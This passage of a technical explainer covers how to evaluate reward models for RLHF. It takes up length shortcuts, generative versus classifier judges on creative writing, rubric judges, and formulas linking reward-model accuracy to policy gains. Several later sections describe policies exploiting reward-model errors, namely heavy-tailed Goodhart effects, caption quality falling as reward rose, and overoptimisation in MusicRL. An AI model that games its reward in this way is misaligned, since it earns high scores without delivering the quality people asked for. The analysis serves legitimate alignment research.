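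Suppose a completeness model is right on 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The developer sorts the pairs by length:

| Pairs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Answers of equal length | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

A reward model that has learned only length always scores the longer answer higher, and it does no better than chance when the lengths are equal. Real models rarely rely on length alone, but a large drop in accuracy on equal-length pairs is a warning sign that the model relies heavily on it. Exact matches are rare, so "equal" can mean within about 10%. The developer should also check that people agree with each other on these pairs. If they don't, even a perfect model would score close to 50%.

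The same check works for any feature that a program can measure. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: a response's length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was and how similar it was to the prompt. The models scored below 0.74 from the text alone, and the best reached 0.84 with the extra inputs, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. These features are clearly worth checking for shortcuts, but the improvement doesn't show whether people cared about them or about something that tends to accompany them.

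### Testing the scores of a multi-aspect model

A model that scores many aspects separately should make shortcuts easier to spot. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores, including correctness, honesty, verbosity and code style. They found that most of the scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the shortcut, but it also removes any real connection between an aspect and length.

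Wang and colleagues report benchmark results only for the combined score, so it's unclear whether each of the 19 scores measures what its name suggests. There are two obvious ways to test this. One is to train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a score will be high or low, which shows how strongly the model encodes that score. The other is to check how often each score is higher for the response people preferred.

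All 19 scores could pass the first test and most could fail the second, even if none of them is faulty. Passing the first test means very little, because ArmoRM computes each score as a weighted sum of its final internal state. A classifier with access to that state should be able to predict the score even if the weights were random.

Failing the second test also proves little if the labels record overall preference. Suppose people prefer the shorter response in 60% of pairs. A perfect measure of verbosity would be higher for the preferred response in only 40% of them. A perfect honesty score would look useless on pairs where both responses are honest and people chose the clearer one. Passing can mislead too, because an "honesty" score that actually measured clarity would do well on those pairs.

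A fairer test uses pairs that people judged on the aspect itself and that differ little in other ways. A developer could take new responses that people have rated from 0 to 4 on several aspects, and select pairs that differ by at least two points on complexity and by at most one on every other aspect. The complexity score should order these pairs well, and better than the other 18 scores do. If the verbosity score does just as well, the complexity score may be measuring length.

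## Can a judge that reasons or follows written criteria do better?

If a classifier reward model for creativity orders only 53% of held-out pairs correctly, testing a different kind of model on the same pairs can show whether the low accuracy comes from the aspect or the model. A single success would prove that people's choices follow a pattern a model can find, but failures are much weaker evidence that no such pattern exists, since another model might succeed.

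Developers have two main alternatives to a classifier. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning, which can include an analysis of a plot or a joke, before it names the better output. A rubric-based judge scores each output on a list of written criteria, and a formula or a small model combines the scores.

### Seven reward models on creative writing

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared classifiers with generative reward models on creative writing in English and Chinese. They had 20 language models write texts in eight genres, from poetry to advertising copy, and removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This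 removed most of the close calls and left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

The study's headline accuracies are 52.7% for classifiers, 53.9% for language models judging without special training, and 81.8% for generative reward models. The first figure averages four classifiers over both languages and the second averages 14 language models, but the third is one model's result on the English pairs alone.

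| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

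The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, still well above the classifiers, but most of the lead comes from one model. The best classifier matched the second-best generative model in English.

The 81.8% result is based on 1,200 pairs, so its margin of error is only about two points. Annotators' choices were therefore far more predictable than they seemed from the classifiers' results, and disagreement between people can't explain why the classifiers did so badly.

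It is much less clear that reasoning made the difference. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scored 25 points lower than the winner in English, even though it is the same size, comes from the same project and also reasons before giving a verdict. Among the 14 language models without special training, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 68.7%.

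The classifiers' training is at least as plausible an explanation. None of them was trained on these annotators' judgements, and AceMath was built to judge mathematics. Fein and colleagues' classifier, trained on tens of thousands of story pairs, reached 78% on its own benchmark.

Ying and colleagues describe the texts as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others averaged 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A preference for longer texts could have raised some models' accuracy, but the study doesn't report how often the preferred text was the longer one. AceMath and the larger Skywork model also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error.

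Some of the wide variation in accuracy between genres is probably due to chance. AceMath scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, and Ying and colleagues take such swings as evidence that the models rely on unstable, genre-specific rules. But nearly every accuracy reported for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, and with seven reward models and eight genres in two languages, a few such results are likely. The winning model's scores in genres with more pairs are more informative, at 89.6% on English fiction and 72.9% on humorous writing.

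### Adding reasoning to the same base model

A fairer test trains both kinds of reward model from the same starting point. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this at Alibaba in *Rewarding Creativity*, using three sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested the reward models on 500 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Classifier | Generative, trained on example reasoning | Generative, after reinforcement learning |
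|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the example reasoning. It judged each training pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only if both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. In the second stage, the model was trained on more pairs and received a reward whenever its verdict was right. After training, the largest generative model was more accurate than Gemini, which scored 60.0%.

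Even here, the two kinds of model differed in more than reasoning. The generative models had about 1,400 worked examples from a stronger model, which the classifiers did not. The training labels may also have differed. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, but an appendix attributes the data for both kinds of model to language models. A 32-billion-parameter classifier barely beat chance after training on relevant pairs, which also suggests a problem with its data or training.

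Other comparisons favour classifiers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, reports 67.7% on writing for a strong classifier and 62.4% for a generative verifier. The generative model did worse on writing than on reasoning tasks, possibly because the writing samples were long and varied in superficial ways. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that judges trained to think first are more accurate on creative writing but worse for training a policy, so accuracy on fixed pairs isn't the only consideration in RLHF.

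### How much of people's taste can be written down?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a shared preference a list of criteria can capture. They collected decisions people had already made about 2.8 million texts, such as upvotes on stories, prizes for papers and approvals of code changes, rather than hiring annotators. They turned these decisions into 42 prediction tasks and compared three predictors on each.

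1. **Programs.** These check anything a computer can measure without judgement. For stories, one program estimates the shape of the plot from paragraph lengths and how the density of verbs rises.
2. **Programs and written criteria.** A language model also scores each text on criteria such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. A further model learns how much weight each score deserves.
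3. **A trained model.** A language model with 8 billion parameters learns directly from the texts and people's decisions. One version also receives the scores from the second step, and the researchers report whichever version does better.

The trained model gives a score without writing any reasoning, so it is much like a classifier reward model.

Spangher and colleagues measure success with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For upvotes, AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen popular text higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1, so an AUC of 0.79 means that the model orders 79% of such pairs correctly. The texts in these pairs were usually written for different prompts, unlike those in the pairs used for a reward model.

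A list of criteria can always be extended, so a low score might only mean that the researchers stopped too early. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria, and drew on more than 53,000 that people had written in rubrics and guidelines. They then estimated the value of what they had missed, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the last round of searching raised AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of the criteria it proposed were new, further rounds should add at most about

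$$G(\mu + \mu^2 + \mu^3 + \cdots) = \frac{G\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If the last round added 0.004 and 40% of its proposed criteria were new, further rounds would add less than 0.003 in total, assuming that the most useful criteria tend to be found first.

The AUCs for stories and jokes posted on Reddit were:

| Predictor | Story upvotes | Joke upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.634 |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 0.721 |
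| Trained model | 0.792 | 0.760 |
| Trained model, corrected for spurious features | 0.737 | 0.641 |

On stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate it would level off at 0.668. The trained model's AUC was 0.792, so the criteria captured $(0.665-0.5)/(0.792-0.5)$, or 57%, of its improvement over chance (0.5). On jokes they captured 85%.

Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were misdirection and how likely people would be to share the joke. But the language model that did the scoring may have learned which jokes were popular, since many Reddit jokes are old and widely repeated, and a lot of them were probably in its training data. When prompted to judge whether a joke would do well, without any criteria, it reached 0.724, slightly better than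 with the full list. The same prompt reached only 0.607 on stories.

### What do the criteria miss?

Part of the trained model's lead on stories has nothing to do with taste, because upvotes also depend on circumstances such as a story's topic and posting time. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such features and subtracted the part of the model's score that these features could predict. This lowered the model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the written criteria.

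The correction is deliberately harsh, because it also removes any real quality correlated with these features. After the correction, the trained model scored below the uncorrected criteria on jokes, and it stayed ahead in only 3 of the 13 tasks where the researchers tried it. Evidence for a gap is therefore stronger for stories than for creative work in general.

Even for stories, the trained model's lead over the written criteria may be smaller than it looks. Posting time and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the trained model did from the text. Accounting for these as well reduced the lead from 0.097 to 0.037. But among stories posted at a similar point in the thread, the lead was between 0.057 and 0.089.

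Most of what the criteria miss can be put into words. Spangher and colleagues had a language model describe each story in 60 words, without access to its upvotes or the criteria. They then trained the same kind of predictor on the descriptions alone. It reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories, so the descriptions captured 77% of what the criteria had missed. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made little difference.

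A plain summary of what happens in a story is therefore more useful than 144 judgements of how well it is written, if a model has learned what this audience likes. For example, 41% of the descriptions of popular stories mentioned a comic twist or subversion, compared with 31% of the descriptions of other stories. A developer could write "has a twist" as a criterion, but it would be hard to list every such pattern and how each depends on the rest of the story. A trained model learns these patterns from thousands of votes. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' work on *New Yorker* captions, learning the audience's taste helped more than having the jokes explained.

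### Do the two findings conflict?

A reasoning model beat the classifiers on Ying and colleagues' pairs, while on Reddit stories a model that writes no reasoning beat a long list of criteria. Differences in training could explain both results. The story model learned from tens of thousands of examples of the votes it had to predict, but Ying and colleagues' classifiers had to make judgements they weren't trained on. Their low scores show that existing reward models transfer badly to creative writing, though a new classifier could still learn to judge it well.

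The best-performing generative model had also been trained on preferences, so its success doesn't show that written reasoning is better than learning from preferences. Language models without preference training did badly in both studies, with 53.9% accuracy on the creative-writing pairs and an AUC of 0.607 on stories.

The labels also differed. Ying and colleagues' annotators had studied a written scoring guide and practised applying it, so their preferences should be unusually easy to express as criteria, whereas Reddit users follow no guide. Spangher and colleagues found that criteria came closest to the trained model on tasks where experts selected the best work, and fell furthest behind on tasks where a crowd voted.

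If a developer's classifier fails on musicality and was trained on something else, the developer should therefore first train a new one on the intended listeners' judgements of musicality. The developer can then train a generative model on the same judgements to test whether reasoning helps. If written criteria do as well as either model, using them gives a reward that is easier to inspect and change. If they do clearly worse, optimising for the criteria alone would leave out part of what listeners value.

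### Training on people's reasons

Generative reward models usually learn from the verdict alone. There are only two possible verdicts, so a model can often be right for bad reasons, and training then reinforces those reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written critiques to try to prevent this. Of its 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 came with a critique explaining the choice.

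They first trained a helper model on the critiques to list the points that a good comparison of two given responses should mention. A second helper checks the reward model's reasoning against this list. If the reasoning covers $m$ points correctly, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its quality is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

Reasoning that covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong has a score of $q = 6/9 \approx 0.67$. The reward model receives a reward of $1+\lambda q$ if it chooses the right response, where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts, and 0 if it chooses the wrong one, however good its reasoning.

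If every attempt at a pair gives the wrong verdict, the rewards are all zero and the reward model learns nothing from that pair. The researchers then show it which points one attempt missed or got wrong, without revealing the right answer, and let it try again. The helpers can also list points for the 48,000 pairs that have no critique. After training, the reward model works without the helpers.

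These are the accuracies for a reward model based on Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters:

| Training | LitBench stories | Writing quality | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| DPO on preference pairs | 69.3% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 66.7% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% | 70.3% |

Checking the reasoning helped on both writing benchmarks, but the LitBench result was almost the same as with DPO and below the 78% that Fein and colleagues' smaller classifier reached after training only on stories. Human critiques didn't make up for having fewer relevant labels.

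Most of the gain on stories came from extending the checks to pairs without critiques. When Li, Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, accuracy on LitBench fell back to 66.6%. The reasoning also improved. GPT-5.5 compared it with human critiques and judged it unreliable in 17% of correct verdicts, against 26% when the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. A small policy trained with the new reward model scored 21.4 on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 19.2 for one trained with the verdict-only model.

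### A rubric for a changing policy

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written rubric that the AI company Reflection used to train its first open-weight language model. The rubric covers nine attributes of a helpful answer: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. A generative reward model uses these attributes to compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from another model, then rates it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring answers one at a time worked less well because the scores for different answers to the same prompt were too close together.

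Reflection used human judgements to calibrate a similar judge for evaluation. Its staff searched automatically for the rubric wording that made the judge agree best with people, and report that this agreement exceeded the agreement between human raters. The comparison favours the judge, because five people rated each pair and the label was the average of the three who agreed most. Like a majority vote, such a label is easier to predict than one rater's choice, so a judge can match it more often than raters match each other. Reflection publishes neither its judge's accuracy nor the human agreement rate.

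The nine attributes also overlapped heavily. A single quality factor explained most of the variation in people's ratings and correlated at 0.95 with their overall preferences. Answers that are good in one way may tend to be good in others, or raters who like an answer may score it higher on everything. Either way, nine separate reward models trained on these ratings would learn much the same thing.

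The importance of each attribute changed as the policy improved. Coverage influenced people's preferences most among early versions of Beam, but focus became more important later. This would make sense if early answers often left out part of what the user asked for. Once nearly all answers are complete, people can no longer choose between them on completeness, and they start to notice padding. A rubric weighted using early outputs would keep rewarding coverage and could make later answers too long. Reflection collected new judgements on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks and periodically recalibrated its judge.

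The recalibrated judge predicted that the final model would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model. Human raters preferred the final model in 56.3%. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in the total, so the match supports using the judge to compare whole models more than it supports trusting its verdict on any single pair.

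## How much can RLHF improve an aspect whose reward model is weak?

A reward model that orders only 57% of pairs correctly can still improve a policy, because RLHF applies its slight advantage over guessing to many outputs. Under a simple statistical model, the song that such a reward model scores highest out of 16 should beat an ordinary one about 61% of the time. Optimising harder should improve the songs further, as long as the scores still track quality in the new kinds of song that the policy learns to make.

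### From accuracy to correlation

Suppose a policy generates many songs for one prompt. Each song has a true musicality, which is how musical the intended listeners would find it on average, and a score from the reward model. Assume the two are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and average musicality rises linearly with the score. The correlation $\rho$ then describes how closely they are related. It is 0 if the score is unrelated to musicality and 1 if it tracks musicality perfectly.

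Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, use this model to study AI agents that choose between computer programs before running them. Take any two outputs, and work out the difference in their quality and the difference in their scores. These differences also have correlation $\rho$, and the reward model is right when they have the same sign. The probability of that is

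$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

If a developer then uses best-of-n, keeping the output with the highest score, true quality rises on average by

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,e_n.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among the policy's outputs, and $e_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Geneticists call this formula the breeder's equation and use it to predict how much selective breeding improves a population. For $n = 16$, the chosen song scores on average about $e_n = 1.77$ standard deviations above the mean, and $\rho$ is the fraction of that gain that carries over to musicality.

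| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Quality gain from best-of-16 | Chance of beating an ordinary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 57% | 0.22 | 0.39 standard deviations | 61% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 | 94% |

When the reward model's accuracy is low, the gain from RLHF is nearly proportional to how far that accuracy is above 50%, and each extra percentage point adds about 0.055 standard deviations. Raising accuracy from 57% to 65% therefore roughly doubles the gain.

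Sampling more outputs is a poor substitute for accuracy, because $e_n$ grows very slowly with $n$. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 61.5% accuracy would need 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from eight.

### From best-of-n to RLHF

RLHF changes the policy itself, at a cost in KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve, the exact solution of the RLHF objective slides the whole curve upwards without changing its width. A slide of $t$ standard deviations costs $t^2/2$ nats, the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural. A budget of $D$ nats therefore raises the score by $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no training method can do better unless the reference policy's scores have heavier tails than a bell curve. If the correlation holds,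 optimising the score improves true quality by at most

$$\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

Best-of-16 raises the score by 1.77 standard deviations, which is close to this limit. It moves the output distribution by at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$ nats, and a shift of that size could raise the score by at most 1.92 standard deviations. With 8 nats, RLHF could raise the score by four standard deviations. Quality would then rise by 0.87 standard deviations with a 57% accurate reward model, 1.82 with a 65% accurate one and 2.83 with a 75% accurate one.

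Low accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a large gain, but the policy has to move much further to achieve it. The 57% model needs about ten times as many nats as the 75% model to produce the same gain, and each nat takes the policy further from the outputs on which the reward model was trained.

At 50% accuracy, the expected gain is zero however long training runs. The developer couldn't tell this from the training curve, because 8 nats raise the score by four of its own standard deviations whether the reward model is 50% or 75% accurate. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the same model in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. The share of any rise in score that reflects real quality is then $\rho^2$, which is about 5% at 57% accuracy, 21% at 65% and 50% at 75%.

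### Correcting for noisy labels

The arcsine formula needs the reward model's accuracy against the true ordering, which random mistakes in the validation labels hide. Solving the earlier formula for annotator error gives the true accuracy $q$ when a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong:

$$q = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

If the observed accuracy is 57% and $e = 0.2$, the corrected accuracy is $0.37/0.6$, or about 62%. This correction raises the estimated correlation from 0.22 to 0.36 and the estimated gain from best-of-16 from 0.39 to 0.63 standard deviations. A low observed accuracy can therefore make a reward model look much less useful than it is.

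The developer can estimate $e$ from the agreement rate, since two annotators who each err at rate $e$ agree with probability $1 - 2e(1-e)$. For $e = 0.2$, they agree 68% of the time. The corrected accuracy is sensitive to this estimate. With $e = 0.3$, the same measured accuracy of 57% would become 67.5%.

Annotators probably make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, which makes the correction smaller. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) models this by treating a person's choice as the true difference between two items plus some normally distributed noise. The arcsine formula then applies to people as well as to reward models. If the difference that an annotator perceives has correlation $\lambda$ with the true difference, two annotators agree with probability

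$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\lambda^2)}{\pi},$$

and dividing the reward model's observed correlation by $\lambda$ gives its true correlation. An agreement rate of 68% means that $\lambda$ is about 0.73, so the reward model's correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.30 and its accuracy from 57% to 60%.

Both corrections assume that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. If annotators tend to choose the louder song and the reward model has learned to do the same, some of its apparent accuracy comes from this shared bias, and the corrections will overstate its true accuracy. They also treat all disagreement among annotators as error. Where listeners' tastes really differ, the corrected figure describes how well the model predicts the average listener's preference, and many individuals will gain less than it suggests.

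### When the correlation doesn't last

The calculation for RLHF depends above all on the correlation holding as the policy changes. Suppose $\rho$ starts at 0.45 but falls steadily to zero as the score rises by four standard deviations. Quality will then improve by 0.9 standard deviations, instead of the 1.8 it would gain if $\rho$ stayed at 0.45. If the correlation then turns negative, further training will make the songs worse.

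Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because it chooses among outputs of the original policy, which are more like those in the validation set. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this difference. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as a stand-in for people's true preferences and optimised a policy against the other nine. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the share of the possible improvement that best-of-n achieved, and at 0.64 with the share that reinforcement learning achieved.

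Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones best predicted the results of best-of-n, while accuracy at telling excellent responses from middling ones best predicted the results of reinforcement learning. This makes sense if reinforcement learning soon moves the policy past middling outputs. An ordinary validation set may contain few of the excellent outputs that the reward model will later have to score accurately.

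Even for best-of-n, Wen and colleagues found outliers that the normal model doesn't predict, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several other studies in which accuracy was a poor guide to a language model's performance after RLHF. So the table above is better for judging which results are plausible than for predicting the result of a single training run.

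### Other assumptions that can fail

The assumption that a reward model's errors follow a bell curve matters most for extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying very close to the reference policy and being no better than it. The policy only needs to produce an output with an enormous score occasionally. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, this doesn't happen, and loosening the KL penalty keeps improving true quality for as long as quality can rise.

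Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. If a policy gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence from the original model would be about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about extreme scores, but Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

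Without an assumption about how a reward model's errors are distributed, its accuracy guarantees very little. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a low rate of misordered pairs doesn't ensure that best-of-n will choose outputs of nearly the highest true quality. A reward model could order almost every pair correctly and still give its highest score to one rare, terrible output, which best-of-n would pick whenever it was among the n samples.

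The gain also depends on $\sigma$, the spread of quality among the policy's own outputs. If a song generator produces 16 nearly identical songs for a prompt, even a perfect reward model can't improve much on the average. Validation accuracy doesn't reveal this problem if the validation pairs came from several generators.

Validation pairs can also be too easy. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs that differ by two standard deviations in true quality. A reward model with $\rho = 0.41$ would order 74% of them correctly, and applying the formula to that accuracy would give a correlation of 0.69. On random pairs from the policy, the same reward model would order only 64% correctly.

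### Music from a 60% accurate reward model

Wu and colleagues' overall-preference model was right 57.2% of the time, but training with it greatly reduced factual errors, which suggests that a weak reward model can be useful. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison with the calculation. It fine-tuned Google's text-to-music model MusicLM in two ways.

One version learned from two automatic scores, one measuring how well a clip matched its text prompt and the other predicting the 1-to-5 rating people would give its acoustic quality. The other version learned from a reward model of users' preferences. Users of a public demo heard two 20-second clips for each prompt and could award a trophy to the one they preferred, with no instructions about what to listen for. The researchers collected 300,000 pairs this way and held out 15,000.

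The preference model reached only 60% accuracy on the held-out pairs, even though it started from MusicLM's own parameters. A model trained from scratch did no better than chance. When the researchers judged 156 of the pairs, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time.

Experienced listeners then compared clips from each version, with 303 ratings per comparison. The win rates leave out ties.

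| MusicLM trained on | Win rate against the original | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | 83% | 3.54 |
| Learned preference model | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic scores, then the preference model | 87% | 3.82 |

The original averaged 3.07. The version trained on both the preference model and the automatic scores beat the version trained only on automatic scores in 66% of decided comparisons, so the preference model added something the automatic scores didn't measure.

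A 74% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 0.91 standard deviations. Without correction, 60% accuracy means $\rho = 0.31$, so the reward model's score would have had to rise by 2.9 standard deviations, which requires a KL divergence of at least 4.3 nats. Correcting for the 60% agreement rate, with errors concentrated on close calls, raises $\rho$ to about 0.56 and lowers the required divergence to 1.3 nats. The corrected figure is very rough because it relies on only 156 comparisons, but the win rate is compatible with a 60% accurate reward model under either estimate.

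The automatic scores fit the formula much less well. Users preferred the clip with the higher acoustic-quality score in only 53.3% of pairs, and the clip with the higher score for matching the prompt in 51.6%. With correlations that low, an 83% win rate would require the score to rise by more than ten standard deviations. The mismatch is probably because the final judges wanted something different from the users. Cideron and colleagues chose the judges for their listening experience and asked them to consider text match and acoustic quality as well as overall appeal. They acknowledge this gap between the two groups. The formula can predict a gain only if the validation labels and the final ratings measure the same thing.

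The ratings also don't show that training on the preference model made the music more musical. That training raised the predicted acoustic quality from 3.5 to 4 and slightly lowered the text-match score. Each listener gave a single overall rating, so some of the 74% could reflect cleaner sound.

Training on the preference model also had to stop sooner. The researchers estimate that overoptimisation began after fewer than 2,000 steps, while the automatic scores took around 10,000 steps to optimise. They stopped at 2,000 steps when training on preferences alone and at 1,000 when they used the preference model after the automatic scores. They chose these stopping points partly by listening to the results, and might otherwise have trained past the best version.

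### Captions, chatbots and jokes

The correlation failed in an experiment from the same year on cartoon captions. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) assembled more than 250 million public ratings of over 2.2 million captions from the *New Yorker* contest. Its reward model ordered 74.05% of pairs correctly, but these pairs were clearly separated, so the model's accuracy on two captions from the same generator was probably much lower.

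One study used human preferences to improve a caption generator through best-of-n, RLHF and DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF had a lower overall win rate than best-of-n. During reinforcement learning, the win rate fell as the reward rose, so the policy was finding captions that the reward model scored highly and GPT-4 rated poorly. GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of captions at the time, and these generators are far behind current ones. But random judging errors would have pulled the win rates towards 50%, which wouldn't explain a steady decline as the reward rose.

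Best-of-n also worked well with very noisy labels from a chatbot app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) trained small reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply. People stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to the last reply, so each label carries little information. Even so, using a 124-million-parameter reward model to choose among four replies lengthened conversations by about 9% after training on 125,000 examples, and by about 50% after training on 24 million examples. The best system in the study lengthened them by up to 70%.

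A large supply of poor labels can evidently train a useful reward model. The test was also favourable, because the researchers measured almost the same outcome they had trained the reward model to predict. Longer conversations don't prove that the replies were better in other ways.

A recent attempt to train a language model to be funnier in conversation was much less successful. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, ran reinforcement learning three times on a 30-billion-parameter model. The humour reward was the probability that another language model would respond with laughter, and the full reward also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition. In the final run, humour had three times the weight of either of the other two main rewards. The combined evaluation score rose by 0.09, but the humour score rose by only 0.0092, short of the target of 0.015 that Larson had set in advance.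 Two repeat evaluations gave humour rises of 0.0148 and 0.0086. No people rated the conversations, so the small rise may not mean that they became funnier.

The formula's limit of $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations for the score assumes that the policy controls what the score measures. Larson's analysis of 12,800 training sessions suggests that the policy had little control over the humour score. The best predictor measured was how much the conversation partner had already laughed, while features of the policy's replies explained only 1.2% of the variation in the score between attempts at the same conversation. In the final run, Larson removed laughter from both speakers' text before scoring, but the humour score still missed its target.

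## Why does a more accurate reward model sometimes train a worse policy?

In experiments, a more accurate reward model often doesn't train a better policy, although the gain formula predicts that it will. A reward model can rank outputs correctly yet score them so close together that training barely changes the policy. It can also rank the validation pairs well but be much less accurate on the policy's own outputs. Or it can make a few errors that hardly affect its accuracy but that the policy learns to exploit.

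### Scores that are too close together

Suppose two reward models rank three songs in the same order, so they are equally accurate on these songs. One scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train the policy in RLHF, make an output more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average. These differences are 50 times smaller with the second model, so if nothing else changes and there is no KL penalty, the policy takes 50 times as long to improve by the same amount.

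With a KL penalty, the two reward models also have different ideal policies. If the policy starts out producing the three songs equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under the first model produces the best song about 22,000 times as often as the worst, compared with only 1.2 times as often under the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's outputs for a prompt. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy, it equals

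$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

They show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both true quality and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, and they prove that it can't quickly become steeper. In the song example, the variance falls by a factor of 2,500, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 14, but the actual time rises by a factor of 50.

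Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy. A reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs in the wrong order can still improve the policy quickly if it scores one excellent output much higher than everything else.

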